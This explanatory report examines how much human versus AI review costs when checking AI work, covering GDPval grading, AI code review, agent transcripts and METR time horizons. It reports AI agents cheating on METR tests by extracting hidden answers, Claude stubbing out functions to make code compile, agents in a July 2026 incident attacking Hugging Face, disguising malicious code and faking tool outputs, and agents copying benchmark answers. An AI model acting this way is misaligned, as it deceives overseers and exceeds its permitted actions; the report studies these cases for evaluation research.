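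The automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, and experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's deliverable, 0 if the grader preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. They defined agreement as 1 minus the difference between two scores, so a tie and a win for either side count as half an agreement. InstructGPT's contractors, who judged short texts, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The GDPval experts' extra time and expertise didn't remove disagreement, though the two measures differ slightly and professional deliverables may be harder to tell apart.

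The gap of five percentage points may understate the grader's shortcomings, because agreement is easy to achieve when one side nearly always wins. A grader that read nothing and always chose the human deliverable would agree with experts on up to 87.5% of GPT-4o's comparisons, but on only about half of the comparisons for a model that wins half the time. Patwardhan and colleagues found higher agreement for weaker models. The automated grader agreed less well with experts on the output of capable OpenAI models, which fits other evidence that models favour their own answers. The grader is therefore least reliable on the models that a developer like OpenAI most needs to test.

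An outside test also suggests this. Inspect Evals' *GDPval*, part of an open-source collection of AI tests, submitted deliverables from GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting to OpenAI's automated grader, which gave them an average score of 47.3%. On OpenAI's official leaderboard, the model had won 31.9% of comparisons, or 34.6% including ties. Inspect Evals gave the model somewhat different tools, so the deliverables differed and the grader may not account for the whole gap.

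The automated grader also has no internet access, can run only Python code, displays some fonts differently and processes sounds other than speech poorly. OpenAI marked 12 of the 220 gold tasks as ungradable for such reasons. Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider the automated grader a full substitute for experts and still recommend human comparison.

### Grading in 2026

OpenAI continued to rely on expert graders for its own results. In June 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI took its figures from the public GDPval leaderboard and described the scoring method as blinded comparisons by experts in each field. The leaderboard gives win rates both with and without ties. With ties included, the best model had reached about 74% by the time of Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues' 2026 conference poster *GDPval*. If a tie counts as good enough and reviews still take 109 minutes, the "try once"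 formula gives a speed-up of about 1.9x at that rate, compared with about 1.3x at the 47.6% reached by the best model in the original test.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs the same 220 tasks but uses AI models to grade the output. Its version, GDPval-AA, at first used a single judge, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. In June 2026 the company replaced it with a panel of three and set the scale so that human deliverables scored about 1000, as systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* reports. By November, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* listed the judges as GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. A single judge from the panel grades each comparison, with access to the request and the reference files.

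GDPval-AA compares models with one another and converts the results into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. In the November version, Artificial Analysis fixed the scale by setting one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600. It had previously used human work as the reference point. The ratings now rank models by the judges' preferences without comparing them with professionals. The company's *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* put Claude Opus 5.5 first at 1866, ahead of models from Meta and Moonshot AI at 1857 and 1856, but each rating had a margin of error of about 25 points, so the order at the top is uncertain. The company had by then removed GDPval-AA from its main index of model intelligence.

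AI judges also grade the newer tests of professional work that Artificial Analysis runs:

- AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks from business projects that last several weeks and include thousands of source files. AI judges check each deliverable against a rubric and also compare pairs of deliverables for quality of analysis and presentation.
- Harvey LAB-AA has 120 legal tasks from the legal AI company Harvey. Three AI judges check each deliverable against between 44 and 90 criteria.
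- APEX-Agents-AA has 452 tasks in banking, consulting and law. A single AI judge grades them, and an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion.

For the rubric checks in AA-Briefcase, the judge sees the deliverable but not the source files it cites, and is instructed not to fail a deliverable merely because it can't verify a source. A false statement with a well-formed citation can therefore pass if the rubric's writers did not foresee the error. Wu and colleagues' contractors also couldn't check the source when they judged summaries without the book.

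When Harvey had human experts compare legal deliverables, invented facts were a main reason they preferred one otherwise thorough document over another. Harvey LAB-AA now uses a separate AI check to compare each deliverable with the case documents, and a task scores zero on the main measure if the check finds a serious fabrication. The check doesn't cover whether the deliverable states the law correctly.

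Artificial Analysis gives no human grading times for these three tests, so there is no figure comparable to GDPval's 109 minutes for projects that last several weeks, where a high review ratio would be most expensive.

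## Reviewing code written by AI

A developer can run a program to see whether it works, which nobody can do with a legal brief. Programmers write tests, which are short programs that give the code an input and compare the result with the expected one. With enough tests, a developer can grade a model's code thousands of times without asking a person. But on most large projects, a second programmer also reviews each pull request (a proposed change to the code) before it's merged into the main version, and much of what that reviewer looks for isn't in the tests.

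### What tests leave to the reviewer

Tests cover only the cases that someone thought of. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which ChatGPT had to write a function that opens only files in a folder named /safedir. Its code checked whether the file's path started with the folder's name. A test with one file inside the folder and one in an unrelated location would pass. But the path of a neighbouring folder named /safedir-old starts with the same letters, so the function would open files there too.

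A reviewer has to think about inputs that the tests leave out, especially those an attacker might choose. The reviewer also needs to know the rest of the codebase, because a change that solves one problem can break something elsewhere. Other programmers will have to modify the code later, so it should be readable, documented and written in the project's usual style. Checking all this can mean reading far more code than the change contains.

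METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with a full review of the same code. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' own programmers had needed an average of 1.3 hours per task. The agent's code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests by hand and judged none ready to merge.

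Four of those 15 had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar errors. One didn't do its main job correctly. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair each of these four, and 42 minutes for each of the 15. The estimates are rough because the researchers made them by comparing the agent's code with the human version.

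The agent saves time only if reviewing and repairing its change takes less time than writing the change by hand, which takes a programmer 78 minutes. If repairs take 26 minutes, the review has to take less than 52. The human versions averaged more than 500 changed lines. If the agent's versions were about as long, a reviewer would have to read at least 580 lines an hour to break even, while finding every fault.

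### Changes that maintainers would not merge

METR (2026) repeated the comparison with maintainers, the programmers who normally decide what goes into a project. It hired four from three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of coding agents. The maintainers were not told which pull requests were AI-written. After METR corrected for the maintainers' inconsistency, roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

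To make that correction, METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore treats 68% as a full score, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scores 50%. On this scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test pass rate. The tests rarely rejected acceptable code. In a small check, they had done so for one issue out of 27.

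Maintainers approved 68% of the human-written code that had previously been accepted, though they rated about 85% of it as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. Experienced reviewers seem to disagree mostly about finishing touches. AI changes still did worse by the same standard, and some of the rejected ones broke other code or didn't solve the problem.

Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer can usually respond to comments and try again, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of passing review. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, and later ones may do better. The changes were also short, and the human versions averaged about 17 lines. METR asked the maintainers to record how long each review took, but its report doesn't include the times.

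### Review at a company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to code review when AI writes most of a company's code. The study followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools.

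By April 2026, the average active developer at the company opened 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. About 90% of all pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. He et al. attribute only part of the increase to AI. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied an individual developer's pull requests by 1.46. Because the company had also grown, total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, which doubled the load per reviewer.

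| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without writing anything. Some of the additional silent approvals may have followed a careful reading, but it seems unlikely that most did. AI review slowed the growth in human work but did not reduce it. The share of pull requests with written human comments fell from 39% to 21%, but the total volume grew to 3.1 times its original size, so the number with written human comments rose by about two-thirds.

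He and colleagues measured elapsed time, including waiting, rather than how long reviewers spent reading. AI-written changes took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. Among changes that received written human comments, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the increase, 114 hours when the queue was at its worst, and 73 hours in 2026. Across all merged changes, the threshold for the slowest tenth peaked at about 66 hours and then fell in early 2026, mainly because more changes skipped detailed human review.

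The quality measures barely changed. Developers merged 85% of pull requests at the end, down from 91%, which He and colleagues consider essentially flat. The merge rate is weak evidence of quality, though, because the review that decides what to merge had become lighter. Reverts, in which developers undo a merged change, are better evidence, and their share of all pull requests fell slightly. After an AI-written change, developers also did not open a bug fix noticeably more often than a new feature.

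Flat revert rates are evidence that unread code didn't regularly break the company's product, since people would then have had to undo much more of it. But developers revert a change only if they notice a fault, trace it to that change and would rather undo it than patch it. Security holes that nobody has attacked yet don't lead to reverts, nor does working code that is hard to maintain. The number of reverts per developer also rose 1.4-fold, though all pull requests rose 1.8-fold. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, and He and colleagues couldn't tell whether these repaired old faults or new ones.

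This company doubled its output despite scarce review time by accepting less human scrutiny of each change. How much it lost by doing so depends on how well the AI reviewers worked.

### CriticGPT and human reviewers

In 2024, OpenAI tested an AI reviewer on its own contractors. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to read a question and ChatGPT's answer and comment on errors, with the aim of helping the people whose judgments train ChatGPT. Those contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes to review a single answer and write up its faults.

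Training a critic on human feedback raises the original problem again, since a rater who can't find the bug can't tell whether the critic is right about it. The researchers solved this by having contractors put the bugs in:

1. A contractor edited ChatGPT's code to introduce a subtle bug and described it as if a reviewer had found it.
2. The contractor ran an existing AI critic and checked that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
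3. The same contractor, who now knew the answer, ranked several critiques of the altered code.
4. The researchers used the rankings to train CriticGPT by RLHF.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors reviewing the code unaided. When the bugs were ChatGPT's own, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked as flawless. The contractors missed bugs mostly because they made fewer comments, and sometimes because they didn't know the software library. By a rough extrapolation, a model not trained on human judgments of this kind would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training compute to catch as many bugs.

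CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Longer critiques caught more real problems but also contained more false or trivial ones, so the researchers had to balance the two. They generated many critiques of each answer and chose the one with the highest total of its reward model score and a bonus for each passage it criticised. A bigger bonus produced longer critiques.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft critique wrote more thorough critiques than contractors working alone. These teams of contractor and model caught about as many bugs as the model alone, with fewer false alarms. The contractors often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own. Their job changed from finding bugs to checking claims about bugs, which is easier when the claim points to a particular line.

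Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a code critic without human raters by rewarding it when its feedback helped another model correct a program. This avoids the cost of human rankings, but the critic learns only about faults whose fixes can be checked automatically.

### AI reviewers in 2026

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested newer AI reviewers on 1,000 past changes from 98 open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. The reviewer was not told that the change contained a bug, and it succeeded if one of its five most serious comments identified the bug. The best reviewer, running Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, found 47.7%.

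Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging and 64.2% of the bugs that were discovered only after merging. A company that replaced its human reviewers with the model would therefore catch some bugs that they would have missed, but it would also let through some that they would have caught. The size of each effect depends on how common each kind of bug is in the company's code.

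The AI reviewers did worse on large, mixed changes and on bugs that can't be understood without knowing distant parts of the code. Performance dropped by up to 25.5% on another 800 changes from a large company's private code, partly because more of the bugs in them required knowledge of the project. Some agents also relied on misleading descriptions of what a change did. Yang and colleagues measured only whether the reviewers found the known bug, so a reviewer could get a perfect score even if its other four comments were wrong.

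False alarms matter more in daily use, because someone has to read them. Yang and colleagues summarise two earlier studies of AI code review, which probably used weaker models. In a controlled experiment, expert developers who had an AI-written review found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they didn't finish sooner. In a company study of 4,335 pull requests, developers acted on many of the AI comments but complained that others were wrong or irrelevant, and pull requests took longer to close.

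### A million lines in 11 days

Jarred Sumner relied on AI review at a much larger scale when he moved Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner wanted to use Rust because its compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had caused crashes in Bun. Up to 64 instances of Claude at a time translated the code in 11 days under his supervision. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so his account is not independent.

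The final change added 1,009,272 lines. Sumner doesn't say how fast he read, so the table uses two assumed speeds for careful review. Both are slower than the 580 lines an hour needed to break even on METR's tasks.

| Code to read | Lines | Time at 200 lines an hour | Time at 400 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Zig | 535,496 | 2,677 hours | 1,339 hours |
| Added lines | 1,009,272 | 5,046 hours | 2,523 hours |
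| Both, side by side | 1,544,768 | 7,724 hours | 3,862 hours |

Even at the faster speed, one person would need about 15 months of full-time work to read just the added lines. Sumner would have had to read 3,800 lines an hour, day and night, to finish within the 11 days.

He estimated that three engineers would have needed about a year, or some 6,000 hours in total, to do the port by hand. The review ratio for the added lines would then be 42% at 400 lines an hour and 84% at 200, well above the 27% in GDPval. The AI usage cost about $165,000, including the AI reviews. If a reviewer earned $100 an hour, reading the added lines once at the faster speed would cost about $252,000. Full human review would have been the project's largest expense and would have taken about 40 times as long as the port itself.

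Sumner checked the port with Bun's existing suite of more than 60,000 tests, which make over a million separate checks. The tests were written in TypeScript, a language that Bun runs, so they worked on both the old and new versions. He merged the port only after every test had passed on all supported platforms, and he confirmed that the software wasn't skipping any tests.

Two instances of Claude also reviewed every change. They saw the new code but not the reasoning of the instance that wrote it, and Sumner told them to assume the code was wrong. In one case, they caught code that had compiled without errors but would have released a block of memory while another part of the program was still using it.

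Sumner read a lot of the code himself, comparing the Zig and Rust versions, but he spent much of his time checking whether the AI reviewers were doing their job. When he saw a recurring mistake, he changed the instructions, which could correct it in many files at once. At one point, Claude was making code compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones and adding long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

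The port introduced 19 known regressions, or things that used to work and no longer did, and the team has fixed all of them. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line both checked a result and performed a necessary step. Rust removes such checks from the version that users receive, so the step disappeared too. Someone comparing the two versions line by line could easily have missed this.

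A careful reader would have had a better chance of catching another regression. Claude had put in a placeholder that cut the maximum number of long filenames from 8.4 million to 270,272, too few for some real projects. A comment next to the number marked it as temporary.

Sumner reports that the new version also fixes 128 bugs found in the last Zig version. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has used the Rust port since June 2026. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside the installed program. Wide use makes serious undiscovered faults less likely, but there may be more regressions than the 19 found so far.

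### Whether anyone needs to read every line

The Bun port is strong evidence that a team can merge code that no person has fully read and end up with a working product. But it was an unusually favourable case, because the old program showed what the new one should do for almost any input, and the tests existed before Claude wrote any Rust. A new feature has no earlier version to compare with. If the agent that writes it also writes its tests, the same misunderstanding can end up in both, and the tests will then pass even though the code is wrong.

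Adding more AI reviewers would help less than a simple calculation implies. If two reviewers each miss 28% of bugs independently, only about 8% get past both, but two copies of the same model probably overlook many of the same bugs. When Yang and colleagues used several agents together, performance improved by only 4.7% at 5.55 times the cost. Their setups were not just pairs of independent reviewers, so this result doesn't measure the overlap directly. Prompting a single agent to explore more of the code improved performance by up to 5.8% and cost only 10% more.

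Human reading is also an unreliable safeguard. OpenAI's contractors missed bugs that a model found, and maintainers rejected almost a third of the human code their projects had already accepted. Good tests and AI review can probably replace most line-by-line human reading for faults that show up when the code runs, and they already find some bugs that people miss.

The case for dropping human review is weaker when the fault is poor design or code that is hard to change. Sumner largely avoided this problem by keeping the Rust so close to the Zig that anyone who knew the old code could understand the new. Yang and colleagues advise putting more human and AI effort into complex changes, and He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may skip human review. Either policy reduces the number of human judgments, but people would be left with the larger, more complicated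 changes, which take the longest to review.

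## Checking agent runs that last for hours

Developers who test an AI agent often need to check how it reached its result as well as the result itself, because an agent can pass a test by cheating or do damage along the way. The evidence is in the record of the run, which can be millions of tokens long.

### The record and the result

The record of a run, also called a transcript or trajectory, lists in order the agent's instructions, its commands and other tool calls, each with its output, and often the model's written reasoning. A single run may contain hundreds of tool calls.

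*AgentPProf* (Zheng, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three agents that each tried and failed to set up password access to a code server. The three records contain 489 operations and 4.6 million tokens, and the paper estimates that reading them would take hours. At 250 words a minute and three words to every four tokens, reading every token would take about 230 hours. Repetition probably explains much of the difference between the two estimates. An agent's software usually sends the earlier steps to the model again with each new one, so the token count can include the same text many times.

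Judging the result usually takes much less time than judging the steps. In the server example, a script can try logging in within seconds, however long the agent worked. Judging the steps means reading at least part of the record, so it tends to take longer as runs get longer.

The result can be misleading, though. The Hugging Face article *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) mentions a simulated airline service desk where an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the tasks, presumably because the right outcome in many of them is to leave the booking unchanged.

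Someone who sees only the result may also be unable to explain what went wrong. Wang and Wang (2026), in *The Observability Gap*, had an agent write code that arranged a house, trees and cars in a 3D scene. A human evaluator saw only the picture, not the code, and told the agent what was wrong with the picture. The instructions ranged from vague to detailed across three groups of ten runs, and no run produced a fully correct scene.

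In one sequence, the agent's code checked each new object for collisions with everything in the scene, including the ground. Every possible position touched the ground, so the program ran out of time before it placed any trees or cars. The evaluator reported that objects were missing. The agent reorganised its code and stopped checking for collisions with the house, which led to overlaps. When the evaluator reported the overlaps, the agent went back to checking everything, and the original fault returned.

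Wang and Wang then told the agent to leave the ground out of the collision checks, and it succeeded within three cycles in all three tests. The study had one evaluator, one kind of task and one family of models, and the hint contained the fix for the bug that had stopped the other groups. Still, 30 quick judgments of the picture had not fixed a bug that someone reading the code might have found at once.

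### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), is a widely cited measure of how long a task AI agents can handle. The 50% time horizon is the length of task that an agent is predicted to complete half the time, where length means the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

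1. METR pays people to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times.
2. An agent attempts each task six times, and software scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

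The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long the agent works on them. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

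| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, counting cheating as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |

The first three readings come from January 2026, before METR corrected a statistical mistake in March. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024.

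The intervals are wide because the test is running out of tasks that are hard enough. The journalist Timothy B. Lee explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR needs some tasks a model can solve and some it can't to locate the model's limit. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

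METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities were still growing exponentially. METR's staff had to judge part of the open-ended work themselves. One task was to design a new test for AI models, and the staff found none of the models' designs useful. Most of METR's earlier measurements relied on automatic scoring rather than human judgment, but automatic scoring doesn't extend easily to open-ended work.

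### Paying people to do the tasks

Even when software scores every run, the scale of the time horizon depends on people doing the tasks. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with an average of about five years' experience, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents. For the original 170 tasks, METR paid extra for speed or success and stopped attempts after eight hours, according to the blog emptysqua.re's review of the 2025 paper.

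These timed attempts are called human baselines, and most of the longest tasks lack them. In January 2026, METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more but had measured human times for only five. The original set had 14 such tasks, six of them measured. METR estimated the times for the rest. The eight-hour limit is one likely reason for the gap, since it prevents anyone from recording a longer successful time.

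Human experts made 71 attempts at the research engineering tasks in METR's collection, according to Hugging Face's article. Each attempt had a limit of eight hours on one to six Nvidia H100 chips. If every attempt used the full eight hours, the experts worked 568 hours. Their labour would have cost about $85,000 at $150 an hour, a rate METR has assumed for expert work elsewhere. The chips would have cost between $1,400 and $8,500 at $2.50 an hour each, so the labour would have cost at least ten times as much as the computing.

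Measuring the other 26 long tasks would cost a similar amount. Three successful eight-hour attempts at each would take 624 hours and cost about $94,000. The total would be higher if some attempts failed or the tasks took longer than eight hours. This is a one-time cost, because METR can use the same human times for every model it tests.

But the tasks have to get longer as models improve. To measure an agent with a horizon of 100 hours, METR would need some tasks much longer than that. One attempt at a 200-hour task would take a person five weeks of full-time work and cost $30,000. Even if judging work is easier than doing it, a baseline still requires a person to do the whole task.

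Short tasks are a poor substitute for long ones when measuring AI ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks between two and 30 minutes long were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Adding baselines for tasks that take a few minutes would do little to improve measurements on long tasks.

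In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR relies on an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of people. METR says its human completion times are probably too long for an expert in a familiar job, because the people it hires start with little background on the task. If all the times were too long by the same factor, correcting them would shrink every horizon by that factor and leave the doubling time unchanged. An error confined to the longest tasks, where most of the times are estimates, would distort the trend because it would mainly affect recent models.

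### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June 2026 result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended mostly on a judgment about the steps the model took. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had run with the same agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

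| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. If the horizon doubles every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores supplied by OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of others.

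Excluding the cheating runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Few tasks are long enough to show where a strong model begins to fail, so the verdicts on those tasks strongly affect the estimate.

To find cheating, METR generally uses AI models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several people then check the flagged runs and decide how to score them. A test involves about 1,000 runs, which should take about a day of computing, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks. Some of that time goes to repairing tasks and equipment.

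This procedure saves a great deal of reading, since spending half an hour on each of the 1,000 runs would take 500 hours. But if an agent cheats and neither software nor staff notice, the run still counts as a success. People also have to decide whether an agent broke the rules or found a clever solution. METR notes that the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

### Reading 1,300 records in six days

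METR had much more to read after AI agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they weren't supposed to have. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the messages and about 1,300 records of individual runs.

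Many of the records contained millions of tokens. If they averaged only one million, reading them all at 250 words a minute would take 65,000 hours, or more than 32 years of full-time work. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI, split over three visits.

The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed sub-agents of their own. These agents looked for patterns and picked out a few passages for the investigators to read. The investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers and used small samples to check their records. For example, they looked for the action that had produced each of 100 random messages, and concluded that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of activity on the message board.

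The AI agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, which was itself too much for three people to check closely in the time. Passages from the records were also hard to interpret without a lot of context, so Wijk and colleagues had to trust the agents' work to a large extent. They found several errors:

- One agent left out a large amount of data when it prepared a figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time.
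- Another agent reported differences between two sets of records that didn't exist.
- A search for faked tool outputs identified 96 records but missed cases that the investigators already knew about.
- A summary failed to make clear that one agent had disguised a malicious code change as a harmless one.

In the last case, the AI reviewer seems to have adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that it had misled them on purpose, but they could not rule it out.

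The investigators believe that a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that the investigation would have been infeasible in the time available without AI help. They had a very large computing budget but were short of time.

They used about $400,000 worth of AI processing, which OpenAI provided free. Three people at eight hours a day for six days would work 144 hours, worth about $22,000 at $150 an hour. On these assumptions, the AI reading cost around 18 times as much as the human time on site. This leaves out writing the report and the help from OpenAI's staff, but the AI reading would still cost more if those added several hundred hours.

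### Tools that reduce the reading

Most tests of agents produce shorter records than the Hugging Face incident did, but often too many to read. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine AI models on nine tests, a total of 21,730 runs. The records contain 2.5 billion tokens, an average of about 115,000 per run. The researchers used an AI model to help search the records from four of the tests.

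The search found that some agents had looked up the test's answers on Hugging Face instead of solving the task. Others had taken actions that would cause serious trouble in real use, such as booking a flight with the wrong credit card. In some failed runs, on a test that tells agents not to guess, models had found the correct answer but withheld it because they weren't sure.

The search also uncovered a data leak in one agent's software that invalidated the agent's results, but Kapoor and colleagues had already paid for the runs. Checking a few records before starting thousands of runs could prevent some of this waste.

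Other researchers have tried to show reviewers where to look. ICML's *From Scores to Process Evidence*, a 2026 keynote abstract, describes a system in which experts define success, milestones and the criteria for review. Software and an AI judge then go through each record and give the experts a short account of the run and its key decisions, with links to the relevant passages. The experts still make the judgment but rely on the software to show them the right evidence.

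Zheng and colleagues' tool, AgentPProf, divides records into named stretches of work and shows the resources each one used. In the three failed attempts at setting up the code server, diagnosing login problems took 21% of the operations but 46% of the tokens. A developer could see from one chart that all three agents had kept trying different ways to connect without fixing the password problem.

The measured saving was smaller than this example implies. In tests where people had marked the faulty steps, AgentPProf reduced the share of the material a reviewer had to inspect by 12 percentage points without ranking the suspicious steps any less well. The benchmark records averaged between eight and 52 operations, so they provide little evidence about runs that last many hours, where reviewers need the most help.

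Researchers can also build long runs out of short ones that are easy to check. In *AgentSynth*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) had AI models propose simple computer tasks, such as saving a file. An agent carried out each task in at most ten steps, an AI judge checked it, and another model proposed the next. A final model combined the series into a single long task, and the hardest of these took 40 to 60 steps. Each run cost about $0.60 to produce, while people had needed between 2 and 17 hours to create each task in three earlier tests.

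Human checkers agreed with AgentSynth's AI judge on 88 of 100 sampled runs. In a separate test, the judge accepted 12% of near misses, such as a file saved under a slightly wrong name. The method works because each part is simple and leaves a result on the screen. Wu and colleagues' book summaries showed what can happen when the meaning of one part depends on another.

### When computing costs more than people

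Kapoor and colleagues' 21,730 runs cost about $40,000 in computing, or $1.84 each. At $150 an hour, $1.84 pays for 44 seconds of an expert's time. Spending ten minutes reading the record of each run would have taken about 3,600 hours and cost $543,000, nearly 14 times as much as the runs themselves. When runs are this cheap, human time costs more than computing unless people leave most of the records unread.

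The balance is different when each run is expensive. Hugging Face's article puts one full test on PaperBench, in which an agent tries to replicate 20 research papers, at about $9,500. With OpenAI's o1 model, each paper costs about $400 in AI usage. Grading a paper costs another $66 with a small AI judge but about $830 with o1 as the judge. At $150 an hour, $830 would pay for about five and a half hours of expert time, so an expert who could grade the paper faster would be cheaper than o1. These prices are for older models, and newer ones may change the comparison.

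Repeated runs show how reliable an agent is, but they add to the computing bill. On one customer service test, an agent succeeded 60% of the time on a single run but only 25% of the time when it had to get the same task right in all eight runs. Running every combination in Kapoor and colleagues' study eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. Developers can shrink older fixed-question tests by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order, but they can shrink agent tests by a factor of only about 2 to 3.5. The repeated runs need little human time if software scores them.

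METR has tested even more expensive runs, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Agents could spend up to $10,000 per run trying to speed up the training of a small language model. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours for each 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. Two older models also seemed to make progress, but careful checking showed that their gains were random noise. At the same hourly rate, an expert could spend eight hours checking a run for $1,200, or 12% of the $10,000 limit.

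## What expert raters are paid and what developers spend

The cost estimates so far have used hourly rates between $7.25, the US minimum wage, and $150, which METR assumes for expert work. Actual pay in 2026 covers a wider range, and many published figures come from companies that profit from attracting raters. These companies also charge developers more per hour than the raters receive, so pay alone doesn't show how much developers spend or whether that spending limits training.

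### How developers buy expert work

Developers find many of their raters through Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and similar companies. Three 19-year-olds founded Mercor in 2023 as a recruitment platform that matched technology companies with engineers abroad, according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Mercor then changed its business because so many AI developers asked for professionals who could produce training data. Its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic.

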